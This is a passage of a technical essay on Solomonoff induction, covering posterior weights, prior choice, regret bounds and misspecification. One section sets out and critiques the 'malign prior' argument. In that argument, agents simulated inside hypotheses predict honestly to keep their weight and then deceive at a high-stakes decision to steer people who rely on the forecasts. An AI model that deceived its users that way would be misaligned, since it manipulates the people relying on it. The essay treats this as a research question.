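Whether a false hypothesis keeps its posterior weight can depend on the data. In one of Hutter's examples, two hypotheses make identical predictions forever if the first bit is a 1, but describe coins with different biases if it is a 0. If they also assign the same probabilities to the first bit and start with equal weights, their weights stay at one half each after a 1, while after a 0 the later bits identify the true hypothesis. We therefore cannot say in advance whether the data will distinguish them.

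### A weight of two thirds for ever

Suppose the true hypothesis is a fair coin and its only rival is "half fair coin, half always 1". Under the rival, a single initial choice with equal chances determines whether the tosses come from a fair coin or are all ones. Each hypothesis has a prior weight of 1/2. As long as only ones appear, the rival gains weight, and after three ones the fair coin's weight is down to 0.18. The first 0 refutes the "always 1" half of the rival. From then on, the rival gives the whole sequence of tosses exactly half the probability that the true hypothesis gives it. The odds against the truth are therefore 1/2, and its weight stays at 2/3 whatever the later tosses are.

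After the first 0, the two hypotheses make the same predictions, so the mixture's predictions are exactly right and the weight stops changing. Solomonoff's proof relates the weights to the prediction errors exactly. The expected logarithm of μ's weight after n bits is ln w(μ) + D_n, where D_n is the relative entropy from the last section, the sum of the expected prediction errors so far. In the example, the weight rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the total relative entropy over all tosses is ln(4/3), or 0.29.

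If the true hypothesis μ is 100 bits long, and so has a prior weight of 2^−100, the expected natural logarithm of its posterior weight starts at −69.3. For the weight to reliably end near 1, this expected logarithm must rise close to 0, which happens only if the predictions accumulate nearly all the error that the theorem permits. A mixture that predicts well from early on does so because other hypotheses already predict as μ does, and those hypotheses keep their share of the weight.

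### How low the weight can fall

A true hypothesis can also end up with very little weight. In an example from the appendix of Bengio and colleagues, two hypotheses differ only about the first bit. The true one gives a 1 probability δ, the other gives it probability 1, and both treat all later bits as fair coin tosses. Suppose δ is 0.01 and the prior weights are equal. With probability 0.99 the first bit is a 0, which refutes the false hypothesis, and the true one has weight 1 from then on. With probability 0.01 the first bit is a 1, and the weight of the true hypothesis drops to 0.0099 and stays there. The data are independent but not identically distributed, so this example shows what can go wrong without the i.i.d. assumption better than the one Bengio and colleagues cite.

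Ville's inequality limits how often such bad luck can happen. The quantity 1/w(μ | x) equals 1 + O(x), so it is also a supermartingale, and it starts at 1/w(μ). The probability that it ever reaches 100/w(μ), which would mean the weight of the true hypothesis had fallen to 1 percent of its prior value, is therefore at most 1/100. Bengio and colleagues state the general result that, for any δ, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior value. They compare 1/w(μ | x) to the price of a stock that never rises on average. If the price had more than a 1 percent chance of growing a hundredfold, an investor could expect to make money by buying at the start and selling if it did.

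Their two-hypothesis example also shows that no better bound holds in general. If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 0.01, there is a 0.01 probability that the sequence starts with a 1, which reduces the hypothesis's weight to 0.000101, or 1.01 percent of its prior weight.

The guarantee covers all times at once and assumes only that the data come from μ. In absolute terms, it can be very weak. A true hypothesis of 100 bits starts with a weight of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and the guaranteed floor is a hundredth of that. Bengio and colleagues still use the guarantee to derive bounds on the probability of harm.

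### Rivals that the universal class always contains

Such rivals occur in every universal class, not only in contrived classes, because the measure ½μ + ½κ is computable whenever μ and κ are. This mixture gives each string at least half the probability that μ does, so its weight never falls below a fixed fraction of μ's. If κ is "always 1" and mixing it in adds 20 bits to the program for μ, the odds against μ can never fall below 1 to 2²¹, or about one to two million. Other choices of κ and other proportions give infinitely many more rivals.

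For M there is an even shorter argument, because M belongs to its own class. Its posterior weight in its own mixture is

w(M) M(x) / M(x) = w(M),

which never changes, whatever the data. No other hypothesis can therefore ever have a weight above 1 − w(M).

The hypotheses that keep posterior weight can also be much simpler than the true one. For example, a coin might be fair except on its first toss, when its probability of showing 1 is a number near 0.6 that takes 100 extra bits to specify exactly. The hypothesis "fair coin throughout" starts with about 2¹⁰⁰ times as much weight as the true hypothesis. The first toss changes this ratio by a factor of at most about 1.25, and the two hypotheses make the same predictions after that, so the posterior weight of the true hypothesis stays at around one in 10³⁰. The mixture still predicts later tosses as well as if it had identified the source.

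Some of the rival hypotheses are themselves learning procedures. In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) consider statistical models with continuous parameters, such as the bias of a coin. For each model that meets some computability conditions, they construct a single program that acts as a Bayesian learner. It assigns every data string the probability obtained by averaging over the model's parameters, to within a factor of about 5.2. The universal mixture therefore contains, as single hypotheses, many predictors that are themselves mixtures.

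A learner of this kind usually loses its posterior weight if the data come from one particular setting of its parameters. It spreads its prior over a continuum, and the penalty for having to find the right region grows with the data. Under the conditions of a theorem by Sumio Watanabe, the ratio of the learner's probability for n observations to the true setting's probability shrinks roughly as n^(−λ), where λ is half the number of parameters in ordinary cases. For coins, λ is 1/2. Laplace's rule gives a string of a million tosses with equally many ones and zeros only about 1/800 of the probability that a fair coin gives it, and its weight relative to the fair coin's tends to 0 as n grows. A learner that reserves some prior weight for the fair coin loses only a fixed factor, so its weight does not tend to 0.

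### Three kinds of failure to identify the truth

"The posterior need not identify the truth" can mean three things, only one of which is about what can be learned from the data.

One reason the posterior weight may not settle on a single hypothesis is duplication. If the hypotheses are programs, two programs may compute the same measure, and the ratio of their weights then never changes. Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1997) use such duplicates in *Patterns, Types, and Bayesian Learning* to separate learning to predict from learning a parameter. An observer ends up predicting as well as someone who knows which copy is the true one, but never finds out which it is. This failure is harmless because, in theory, one can add up the weights of all programs that compute the same measure, although no general procedure can decide whether two programs compute the same one.

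Merging is a more substantial failure, because measures that merge are still different hypotheses. In the example with the odd first observation, they assign different probabilities to that observation, however much data follows. Failing to identify the true measure does not harm forecasts of the future, but it matters to someone who wants to explain the past.

The third failure lies in the way one writes the mixture down, since the same function ξ can be a weighted sum in many ways. Half a fair coin plus half of "half fair coin, half always 1" is the same function as three quarters of a fair coin plus one quarter of "always 1". The data 1, 1, 0 give these results:

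| Data so far | Fair coin's weight if its rival is "half fair coin, half always 1" | Fair coin's weight if its rival is "always 1" | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.700 |
| 1, 1 | 0.286 | 0.429 | 0.786 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.667 | 1 | 0.500 |

Both descriptions give the same predictions, but the fair coin's weight converges to 2/3 under one and to 1 under the other. The limit therefore depends on the chosen list of hypotheses and weights, not on ξ alone.

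A universal mixture M can be written as a weighted sum of semimeasures in very many ways. The two ways of building M are equivalent by a representation theorem that allows any computable weights in the sum, which Sterkenburg credits to Wood and colleagues and to his own earlier work. Sterkenburg's *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) shows that every universal prior is a mixture with computable weights over the same fixed list of semimeasures, provided that the list comes from a computable list of all monotone machines. One can also replace the coin tosses with any computable measure that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. So M determines every prediction, but the posterior weight of μ also depends on how M is written as a sum.

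In *Bayesian Representation of Stochastic Processes under Learning* (1999), the economists Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky ask whether one way of writing a mixture is more natural than the others. They propose two requirements. The components must be learnable, meaning that an observer who starts from the mixture comes to predict as if they knew the true component. The components must also be sufficient for prediction, meaning that the data don't help someone who already knows the component forecast the distant future.

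One could write a coin whose bias is drawn at random as a single component, but observing the tosses would then improve the forecasts. One could also use a separate component for every infinite sequence, but no observer could learn which one is true. The natural components are the coins with known biases. By the same standard, "three quarters fair coin, one quarter always 1" is the natural form of the mixture in the table. The alternative "half fair coin, half always 1" is not sufficient for prediction, since a single 0 changes its forecast for every later toss.

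Jackson and colleagues prove that a representation of this kind exists and is unique if the process satisfies a mixing condition. In the 1997 version, the condition is roughly that, after enough data, events in the near future give almost no information about those in the far future. The representation in that version is unique only up to differences that do not last. For example, a fair coin is also an even mixture of two coins that show heads with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 on the first toss and are fair afterwards, and the definition counts the two descriptions as equivalent.

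The result does not seem to help with universal mixtures. Jackson and colleagues describe a process that violates their condition because it keeps introducing new coins of unknown bias and returns to each infinitely often. If the biases are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, the process is computable. A universal mixture then includes it as a hypothesis and merges with it when it is true, so the mixture also violates the condition.

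### Belief in events

The probability that ξ gives to an event is more robust than the weight of a hypothesis. It depends only on ξ, not on how we write ξ as a sum, and for measures it converges to the truth. If an event has μ-probability 1, merging implies that ξ's probability for it tends to 1 with μ-probability 1. The weight of μ is equally robust only when "μ is the source" is equivalent to a statement about the sequence. This holds when the rest of the mixture is singular to μ, because some set of sequences then has probability 1 under μ and 0 under every other hypothesis in the mixture.

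A simple example seems to contradict this. Under one hypothesis, all even-numbered bits are 0 and the others are fair coin tosses. Under a second, all odd-numbered bits are 0 and the others are fair coin tosses. Each has a prior weight of 1/2, so ξ initially gives the event "all even-numbered bits are 0" probability 1/2. Suppose that every bit is a 0. The event is true, but ξ's probability for it falls to 1/3 after each odd-numbered bit and returns to 1/2 after each even-numbered one, forever, because the hypotheses take turns assigning the next 0 probability 1 while the other assigns it 1/2.

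No theorem fails here, because the all-zeros sequence has probability 0 under both hypotheses in the class. If we add the hypothesis "always 0" with any positive weight, its weight relative to each of the others doubles every two bits, and the probability of the event tends to 1. The universal class contains a deterministic hypothesis like this for every computable sequence, so if we treat M as a measure, its probability for any event that is true of a computable sequence tends to 1 along that sequence.

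Leike and Hutter apply this to an old puzzle about confirmation. Each observation records whether an object is a raven and whether it is black. Let H be the event that no non-black raven ever appears. If H is certain under the true μ, then M's probability for H tends to 1 with μ-probability 1, although no finite number of observations could prove H.

The convergence is extremely slow. After t observations, the probability of a later exception is still at least of the order of 2^(−m(t)), where m(t) is the length of the shortest program that prints some number no smaller than t. As with the run of ones in the last section, this is because some programs print an exception at an easily described step. A program that prints its first exception at step 10¹⁰⁰ is just as compatible with a billion observations as with a million. m(t) goes to infinity more slowly than any computable function that does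 so, so there is no computable rate of convergence.

The probability of a true hypothesis can also fall on its way to 1. Under Nicod's criterion, each black raven is evidence for H, the hypothesis that all ravens are black. Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior that violates this criterion at the first observation. It assigns probability 1/2 to an endless series of things that are neither black nor ravens, 1/4 to an endless series of black ravens, and slightly less than 1/4 to one black raven followed by non-black ravens forever. The remainder goes to the Solomonoff mixture M. The prior probability of H is therefore at least 75 percent. A black raven at the start rules out the series without ravens, which supplied most of that probability. If M's share is 1 percent, the probability of H drops to 53 percent or less.

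An observation makes H more probable exactly when the odds against H are higher among the programs it refutes than among those that remain. The refuted programs include those that print the data so far and then nothing more. Such programs never print a non-black raven, so they count in favour of H until the next observation eliminates them. Because of them, M's probability for H falls infinitely often on every computable sequence without non-black ravens, even though it converges to 1. Under Solomonoff's normalised version of M, which removes the missing probability, the probability of H falls only finitely often on these sequences.

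Leike and Hutter conclude that we should reject Nicod's criterion rather than Solomonoff induction. Their first example supports them, since any Bayesian with those prior probabilities would respond to the black raven the same way. The infinitely many later drops are harder to defend, because they come from programs that stop printing, and a forecaster who knows that the sequence continues has no reason to count those programs.

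## What does a badly chosen prior cost a predictor?

Even with a badly chosen prior, a predictor's total expected error stays below a fixed limit, however long the sequence runs. The prior enters Solomonoff's bound only through the term ln(1/w(μ)), where w(μ) is the weight on the true hypothesis, so the weights of the false hypotheses don't affect the guarantee. Because the term is logarithmic, even a minute weight on the truth gives a moderate bound. But the bound doesn't specify when the errors occur, and an error at one step can matter more than all the others together.

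### The price in bits

Logarithmic loss is a convenient unit for this price. A forecaster who gave probability p to the bit that then came up loses log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 10 bits for 1/1,024. Since the probabilities of successive bits multiply, the losses add up, and a mixture's total loss on the string x is log₂(1/ξ(x)). Dominance then gives in one step

log₂(1/ξ(x)) − log₂(1/ν(x)) ≤ log₂(1/w(ν)).

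The left side is the mixture's regret relative to the hypothesis ν. Sterkenburg points out that this bound holds on every string, so it doesn't require the assumption that ν generated the data. With the universal weights, the regret is at most K(ν) bits.

Suppose μ takes 100 bits to describe on one universal machine and 1,100 bits on another. Its prior weight is smaller on the second machine by a factor of about 10³⁰¹, but the cap on the expected squared error rises only from 34.7 to 381. If μ is deterministic, the predictor may give the correct bit a probability below 1/2 at up to 1,100 steps instead of 100.

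A contrived machine shows that the extra 1,000 failures can happen. Let V be a machine that reads up to 1,000 input bits before it prints anything. If the first 0 is in position k, V prints k − 1 ones and then zeros forever. If all 1,000 bits are ones, V passes the rest of its input to an ordinary universal machine U and prints what U prints. V is universal because it can imitate U, but every program for U needs 1,000 more bits on V.

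Suppose the data are an endless run of ones. At step k, the inputs that could still have produced the data begin with k − 1 ones. Half of the inputs that begin this way have a 0 next, and these make V print a 0 at step k. The right bit therefore gets a probability just under 1/2 at each of the first 1,000 steps. After that, V's forecasts are the same as U's.

A small change to V puts all the log loss in a single step. Suppose V prints a million ones and then zeros forever, unless its first 1,000 input bits are all ones. The predictor's forecasts are then almost perfect for a million steps, but it gives the correct next bit, another one, a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ or less. The total log loss is roughly 1,000 bits in both cases.

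### What the invariance theorem guarantees

The usual defence against such examples is the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c, the length of an interpreter for U written for V, such that every program for U has an equivalent for V that is at most c bits longer. It follows that

M_V(x) ≥ 2^(−c) M_U(x), for every string x.

The constant does not depend on x, so its effect per symbol shrinks as x gets longer. If c is 1,000 in both directions, the geometric mean probability per symbol can differ by up to a factor of 2 on a string of 1,000 bits and by up to 0.07 percent on a string of a million bits.

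The theorem sets no limit on c itself. Sterkenburg distinguishes two orders of choosing. The averages per symbol converge if one fixes two machines and then lets the data grow, but if one picks the machines after fixing the data, the ratio between the two probabilities can be anything. For example, given any record of past data and any continuation, there is a universal machine that prints both unless its first ten input bits are all ones. The mixture built on this machine gives the record and continuation together a prior probability of at least 99.9 percent, although programs for the original machine become at most ten bits longer.

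Under a computable truth μ, two universal mixtures do come to agree, since each converges to μ with μ-probability 1. Solomonoff's theorem even limits their total disagreement. If a and b are their forecasts for a 1 and p is the true probability, then (a − b)² is at most 2(a − p)² + 2(b − p)². The expected sum of their squared disagreements is therefore at most

ln(1/w_U(μ)) + ln(1/w_V(μ)).

If the true hypothesis takes 100 bits to describe on one machine and 1,100 on the other, the bound is 832. The two forecasts could then differ by more than 0.1 at tens of thousands of steps without violating it.

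The agreement does not extend to every sequence. Sterkenburg cites a result from his own dissertation that for each pair of universal mixtures there are sequences on which their predictions do not converge, although such sequences have probability 0 under every computable measure. He also reports an argument by the philosopher Sven Neth that two replies defenders of the theory often give are incompatible. They answer the objection that the predictor is incomputable by pointing to computable approximations, and the objection that it depends on the choice of machine by pointing to agreement in the limit. But two computable approximations need not agree in the limit, even when the source is computable.

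### Is any machine privileged?

If one machine were the right one, a bad prior would harm a predictor only because someone had chosen the wrong machine. Many authors hope that simplicity picks out such a machine, or at least a small family of them. Sterkenburg doubts this. Any probability distribution can serve as a simplicity measure, because one can always build a code that gives short descriptions to whatever the distribution makes probable. A preference for simple hypotheses therefore doesn't favor any particular hypotheses until someone specifies the code.

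Sterkenburg's second objection is to treating the universal mixture as a gold standard for practical methods to approximate. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and limit on computing time, so the advice to approximate the ideal rules out no computable predictor. He allows that a good argument for one natural machine may exist, but it would have to come from outside the theory, because the theory's reliability theorem supports all universal machines equally.

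Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, agree that any prior can be described as a preference for simplicity, and they propose to replace simplicity with accessibility. A method's accessibility depends on how many bits it takes to specify the method, given the knowledge and resources the forecaster already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with an internet connection can fetch it with one short command, and someone who knows the play needs only the title.

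To make this precise, they give the universal machine a second tape, q, which holds everything the forecaster can already consult. M^q(x) is the probability that a random program prints x when it can also read q. Now consider a rival predictor with code p. Ebtekar and colleagues measure how much p "knows" about the data by

I(p : x) = log₂(M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x)),

where M^(p,q) is the universal mixture that can read both p and q. This is the number of bits by which access to p would improve the forecasts of x. They prove that the regret of M^q against the rival is at most I(p : x) plus a constant that depends only on the machine.

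The proof uses a program of fixed length that runs whatever predictor is on the tape. The mixture that can read p and q includes this program, so it gives x at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the rival gives it. Dividing both probabilities by M^q(x) and taking logarithms yields the bound.

This bound can be far smaller than the length of the rival's code. The last section described a coin that is fair except on its first toss, whose bias near 0.6 takes 100 extra bits to specify. The mixture can lose only about a quarter of a bit more against this hypothesis than against "fair coin throughout", because the extra code affects a single toss. A bound based on code length would allow it to lose 100 bits more. Ebtekar and colleagues give the extreme case of a predictor whose code is infinitely long because it includes an endless string of random bits, yet contains almost no information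 about the data.

They also prove that no short program can be expected to write a predictor with much information about x, even with the help of coin tosses. A programmer who starts from q can therefore beat M^q by a wide margin only through luck. This guarantee is relative to realistic competitors and, as they acknowledge, does not mean that M^q will predict well.

Their answer seems good for everyday differences between programming languages. If a forecaster has an interpreter for a second language on file, switching to that language takes only the few bits needed to find the file. But the added constant still depends on the underlying machine. On the machine V above, even an instruction to look up a file takes 1,000 extra bits, so the theorem still allows the 1,000 poor forecasts. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that one can choose a machine on which all their constants are small. That choice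 is sensible, but it is also the kind of outside judgement that Sterkenburg says the theory needs.

### When the error falls on the step that matters most

Suppose the true hypothesis is "always 1" and its only rival is "1 at every step except step 1,000", with prior weights of 1 percent and 99 percent. Both hypotheses predict 1 for the first 999 steps, so their weights don't change and the mixture is right every time. At step 1,000 the mixture assigns a 99 percent probability to 0. When a 1 appears instead, the rival's weight falls to zero, and every later forecast is perfect.

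The forecaster's record is excellent by the usual standards. Its squared errors add up to 0.98, well below the cap of ½ ln 100, or 2.3, and it only ever makes one wrong guess, at step 1,000. But suppose a wrong guess costs $10 million at that step and $1 at any other. The forecaster then loses $10 million, while someone who made six wrong guesses at other steps would lose $6.

Hutter's bound requires losses to lie between 0 and 1, so it still applies if we divide all losses by $10 million. It then caps the forecaster's total loss at about $92 million. Adding the stakes to the data, so that the hypotheses can refer to them, would not help, because observations cannot separate two hypotheses before the first step at which they disagree.

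A prior that favours short programs offers some protection, because an exception at step n reduces a hypothesis's weight by a factor of about 2^(−K(n)), as in the earlier case of M and a run of ones. The danger would be greater if some short programs failed at high-stakes steps without having to list them. (An agent that chooses its own actions faces the further risk that a bad prior stops it from ever trying the action that would correct its beliefs.)

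### The argument that the universal prior is malign

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that the universal mixture does contain such programs. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, developed the argument and collected objections to it. "Malign" here means that agents inside some of the hypotheses would use the forecasts to steer whoever relies on them. The argument runs as follows:

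1. The universal mixture weights programs by length and ignores how long they run. A program that simulates an entire universe from simple laws can therefore have a large weight.
2. In some simulated universes, life evolves and produces reasoners who have goals and gain control over much of their surroundings.
3. The reasoners work out the laws of their universe. They realise that some short programs simulate it and print what happens at one particular place, and that whoever controls that place controls the output.
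4. They search for people in other universes who use the universal mixture for important decisions, and they make the output match the data that those people observe. The program predicts correctly and keeps its posterior weight.
5. When an important decision comes, they change the output to whatever would lead to the decision they want.

Xu illustrates the third step with a program that simulates our own universe and prints a 1 for every hour after the year 2100 in which there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon. By adding or removing iron, we could control what that program contributes to the universal mixture. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives a hypothetical example of an important decision, in which people use an inductor to predict what a person will write after thinking for a year in a sealed room.

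An obvious objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then deviates must be longer than one that never deviates. Xu replies that the deviation needs no extra code, because the reasoners plan it themselves and the program contains only the laws that gave rise to them. This answers the objection as stated, but it does not show that the reasoners' program has enough weight to affect the mixture's predictions.

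### How much weight would the reasoners have?

An honest program simulates our universe and prints what our sensor records, so it has to specify our laws of physics and the sensor's address. The reasoners' program specifies the laws of their universe and the place where they write their output, and the reasoners then have to find us. Suppose they divide their efforts among important decisions in proportion to the weight each has under honest programs. If important decisions make up a share s of the total honest weight, each one's share of the reasoners' efforts is 1/s times its share of the honest weight. A reasoners' program of c bits therefore outweighs the honest one at these decisions if 2^(−c) is larger than s.

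Xu gives rough figures for both sides. People competing to write the shortest code have written Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells with very simple rules, in as little as 6 bytes. He guesses that a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life would fit in 8 bytes, and allows 2 more for the output channel. His total is about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, within a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The guess about the starting pattern has little support. He cites one pattern that grows forever and another, in a variant of the game, that copies itself, but both are a long way from intelligent life.

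For the share s, Xu supposes that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a machine on which the reasoners' universe is short, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together these assumptions come to 30 to 40 bits, far less than 128, so on these figures the honest program wins easily.

Xu also estimates that the facts that identify an important decision made with this prior amount to at least a megabyte. That would be more than enough, though he admits that this reasoning may be backwards. The megabyte seems the wrong quantity to compare, because the reasoners also have to get most of that information right. They gain only the part of the sensor's address that follows from the decision being important. If that part singled out one of 10⁴⁰ equally simple places, it would amount to 133 bits, which would be just enough.

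Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) makes much the same comparison, calling the reasoners' universe Adversaria and the forecaster's Predictoria. An honest program has to specify that the data come from a sensor on an inhabited planet and not, say, from the inside of a star. Adversaria's inhabitants would have reason to simulate only decision makers, so their program doesn't have to specify most of this. Wyeth finds it unclear whether this saves more bits than specifying Adversaria's laws requires.

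He quotes a reply by Wei Dai, who considers the case where both universes have the same laws and differ only in their starting conditions. If Adversaria runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria, and each has about as much weight as the original, the simulations together far outweigh it. The number of copies matters less than it seems to, because although a trillion copies have about 2⁴⁰ times the weight of a single one, telling them apart takes an address of at least about 40 bits on average. If the two universes are otherwise equally simple, the copies together outweigh the real planet when a typical copy's address is less than 40 bits longer than the planet's own.

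Wei Dai also suggests that Adversaria could end each simulation after intervening and start a new one from an unaltered copy, so that its share of the weight never falls. Wyeth answers that the program must then specify the moment of intervention. Moments with short descriptions become rarer over time, so forecasters in Predictoria should eventually stop expecting interventions. But description lengths grow so slowly that this could take a very long time.

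If an honest program for a deterministic truth is in the mixture, the bounds limit how often the reasoners can deceive. If the reasoners start with a trillion times the honest program's weight, the halving argument for deterministic sequences shows that the right bit can get a probability below 1/2 at most about 40 times. In the comments on Wyeth's post, one reader relies on an error bound of this kind, and another replies that a hypothesis with goals can wait any length of time before it makes a false prediction. The first reader is right about a long series of small decisions, but the second is right about a single decision with enormous stakes.

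### Could the reasoners carry out the plan?

In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) objects to the step in which the reasoners look for people who use the universal mixture. The reasoners live inside a program, and no program can compute the universal mixture, so they cannot simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate people who use a computable substitute, but it is unclear whether they have any influence over that substitute.

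The objection also holds that a substitute that runs all short programs would run the reasoners' own universe. By simulating the substitute's users, the reasoners would therefore indirectly simulate themselves, always more slowly than real time. When their simulation reached the moment at which the substitute reads their output, that moment would already be in their past. The objection adds that people with limited time would choose a method that favours fast programs, and a program that simulates whole galaxies before making one forecast is extremely slow. On this view, the reasoners can influence the universal mixture but cannot work out how to use that influence, and they get almost no weight in the methods they can analyse.

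A commenter on the post answers that approximate knowledge is often enough. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess what makes it trust an adviser without building a copy of it. The commenter also thinks it is a fair idealisation that capable reasoners would approximate the universal mixture well. nostalgebraist responds that some idealisations fail however small the error. Engineers who ignore the thin layer of slow air next to a wing get the behaviour of the whole wing wrong, and a system that contains a model of itself may be just as sensitive to small errors.

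The analogy with the experts shows that influence doesn't require a perfect simulation, but the reasoners have a harder task than the experts because they must assign good probabilities to every bit of a long record before the decision comes, or their program loses its weight. Xu concedes that the reasoners would need more computation if the use of the prior depended on precise historical details. He expects that some universes would have spare computing power and that the same computation could be used to influence many targets.

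The reasoners also need a motive to use those resources. Wyeth suspects that caring about influence over other mathematical universes is a philosophical mistake, and if so, they would have none. He adds that intelligent life may have to appear early in Adversaria, because specifying a very late time could take too many bits. In response to a similar worry, Xu says that some huge numbers have short descriptions, and that honest programs also have to specify a late starting time.

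Another objection is that groups of reasoners with opposite goals would cancel each other out. Xu replies that the simplest universe may have most of the weight, because each extra bit of length halves a program's share. He adds that a hundred equal groups could agree to each act with a probability of 1 percent. Even without such an agreement, cancelling would not restore a good forecast. Suppose the next bit is certain to be a 1, and two equally weighted groups dominate the mixture, one printing 0 and the other 1. The mixture would then give 1 a probability of only about 1/2.

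Wyeth originally thought the universal mixture was making no mistake, because a forecaster who might be in a simulation should take that possibility seriously. He changed his mind because the mixture has no built-in assumption that its data will reach a predictor, so it assigns too low a probability to its own situation. He still guesses that the prior is not malign in practice. A reviewer of Xu's post is more worried and thinks the problem would affect any powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations of its observations, whether or not it uses Solomonoff's mixture.

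Two proposed defences change the prior. A speed prior also penalises programs for their running time, which would penalise slow simulated universes most. Xu doubts that this is a complete remedy, partly because Evan Hubinger has argued that the fastest way to solve a problem may be to search for another program, which could itself have goals. The other defence is to use precise historical details to choose the forecaster's universal machine. Reasoners who could not reproduce those details would not know which machine to target, and would lose the 20 to 30 bits that Xu attributes to that choice. This works only if the history is hard to simulate and groups of reasoners cannot coordinate to cover all the machines between them.

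## What happens when the truth is not in the mixture?

When the true hypothesis has no prior weight (misspecification, in statistics), none of the convergence theorems so far applies. On every sequence, the mixture's total log loss still exceeds that of each hypothesis in the class by at most a fixed number of bits. But its forecasts may never settle, and it can make far more wrong guesses than one of its own hypotheses. No program can avoid this situation, because every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence.

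### A guarantee without a true hypothesis

By dominance, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis ν in the class by at most log₂(1/w(ν)) bits (see the last section). This bound holds whether the data come from coin tosses, an adversary or a process that no program can simulate. But it only limits the mixture's loss relative to the hypotheses in the class, so if they all forecast badly, the mixture may too.

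Sterkenburg relates the bound to an old defence of induction. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach accepted that no one could prove in advance that induction would succeed, but hoped to show that it succeeds whenever any method can. If the only methods open to us are programs, a mixture over all computable predictors comes close to this, because it has a low log loss whenever one of those predictors does.

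A stronger guarantee would be that the mixture's forecasts for the correct bits tend to 1 whenever some hypothesis's forecasts do, but Sterkenburg points out that this does not hold in general. A class of two hypotheses shows why. Suppose the data are an endless run of ones. Hypothesis A gives the first 1 probability 1, and gives the 1 at each later step t probability 1 − 1/t. Hypothesis B gives every 1 probability 1, except at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where it gives probability 1/2. After 2ᵏ steps, both have given the data a probability of exactly 2⁻ᵏ, so neither gains a lasting advantage in weight. With equal prior weights, B has about two thirds of the weight just before each power of two, so the mixture gives the next 1 a probability of only about 2/3. These drops recur forever, although A's forecasts tend to 1 and the mixture's total loss is never more than one bit above A's.

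This failure cannot occur with the universal class. If a computable hypothesis gives the correct bits probabilities that tend to 1, a program can print the sequence by listing the first few bits and then always choosing the bit that the hypothesis makes likelier. The sequence is therefore computable and has its own hypothesis in the class.

### A posterior that swings forever

When the data are independent tosses of one coin, leaving the true hypothesis out of the mixture often does only moderate harm. Bengio and colleagues note that the posterior then concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. Suppose the coin is fair and the mixture contains two hypotheses, which give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 for a 1. On average, each toss adds 0.067 to the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of 0.6. After a thousand tosses, the odds are typically around 10²⁹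 to one, and the mixture forecasts 0.6 from then on.

Their appendix covers the case of a tie. The coin is fair, but the only hypotheses with prior weight give a 1 the probabilities p and 1 − p, with equal weights. If S is the number of ones minus the number of zeros so far, the log-odds between the two hypotheses are

S · ln(p/(1 − p)).

S is a random walk that goes up or down by 1 with equal probability. With probability 1, it keeps reaching arbitrarily large positive and negative values, so the posterior weight of each hypothesis keeps coming arbitrarily close to 1 and then arbitrarily close to 0.

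For p = 0.6, each step of the walk changes the log-odds by 0.405 nats (units of natural logarithm, each about 1.44 bits). After a million tosses, S has a standard deviation of 1,000, so log-odds of about 400 nats, or odds of about 10¹⁷⁶ to one, are typical. Someone who treated these odds as evidence would be practically certain of a false hypothesis, and after enough further tosses would be just as certain of the other false hypothesis.

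The mixture's forecast before any data is the average of 0.6 and 0.4, which is exactly right. Updating makes the forecasts worse, moving them close to 0.6 or 0.4 at nearly all later steps. After a million tosses, the mixture has lost about 20,000 nats more than a forecaster who always said 0.5. This is consistent with the regret bound, which guarantees only that the mixture loses at most ln 2 (about 0.69) nats more than the better of its two hypotheses.

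The universal class contains the fair coin, so the truth has to be stranger to cause trouble there. The post *Two Questions about Solomonoff Induction* raises the case of a coin whose bias θ is a number that no program can compute. Here the class has no true hypothesis, but it does contain one that learns, namely Laplace's rule. For any θ, the true probability of a string of n tosses is at most n + 1 times the probability L(x) that Laplace's rule gives it. Putting this into the proof of Solomonoff's theorem yields

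Σ E[e_t²] ≤ ½ [ln(n + 1) + ln(1/w(L))]

for the errors in the first n forecasts. If Laplace's rule takes 20 bits to describe, the sum over a million tosses is at most 13.9, so the typical error is below 0.004.

The bound grows with n, so it doesn't prove that the errors tend to 0. But L is a computable measure, so M's forecasts converge to L's with L-probability 1. Drawing data from L is equivalent to choosing a coin's bias θ uniformly between 0 and 1 and then tossing the coin. M's forecasts therefore converge to θ with probability 1 for every θ outside a set of total length zero. Since the computable numbers also have total length zero, this result covers almost all incomputable biases, but it doesn't prove convergence for any particular one.

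### Guesses instead of probabilities

When the truth is not in the mixture, the posterior favors the hypothesis with the lowest expected log loss, which may not be the one that leads to the fewest wrong guesses. Suppose a coin shows 1 with probability 0.6, and two hypotheses give a 1 the probabilities 0.49 and 0.99. The first is much nearer to the truth in relative entropy (0.024 nats against 1.18), because the second gives each 0 a probability of only 0.01. The posterior therefore settles on the first, and a forecaster who uses the mixture to guess the likelier bit will then always guess 0 and be wrong 60 percent of the time. Under the second hypothesis, the forecaster would have guessed 1 and been wrong 40 percent of the time. Over a million tosses, using the mixture leads to about 200,000 more wrong guesses than using the second hypothesis alone.

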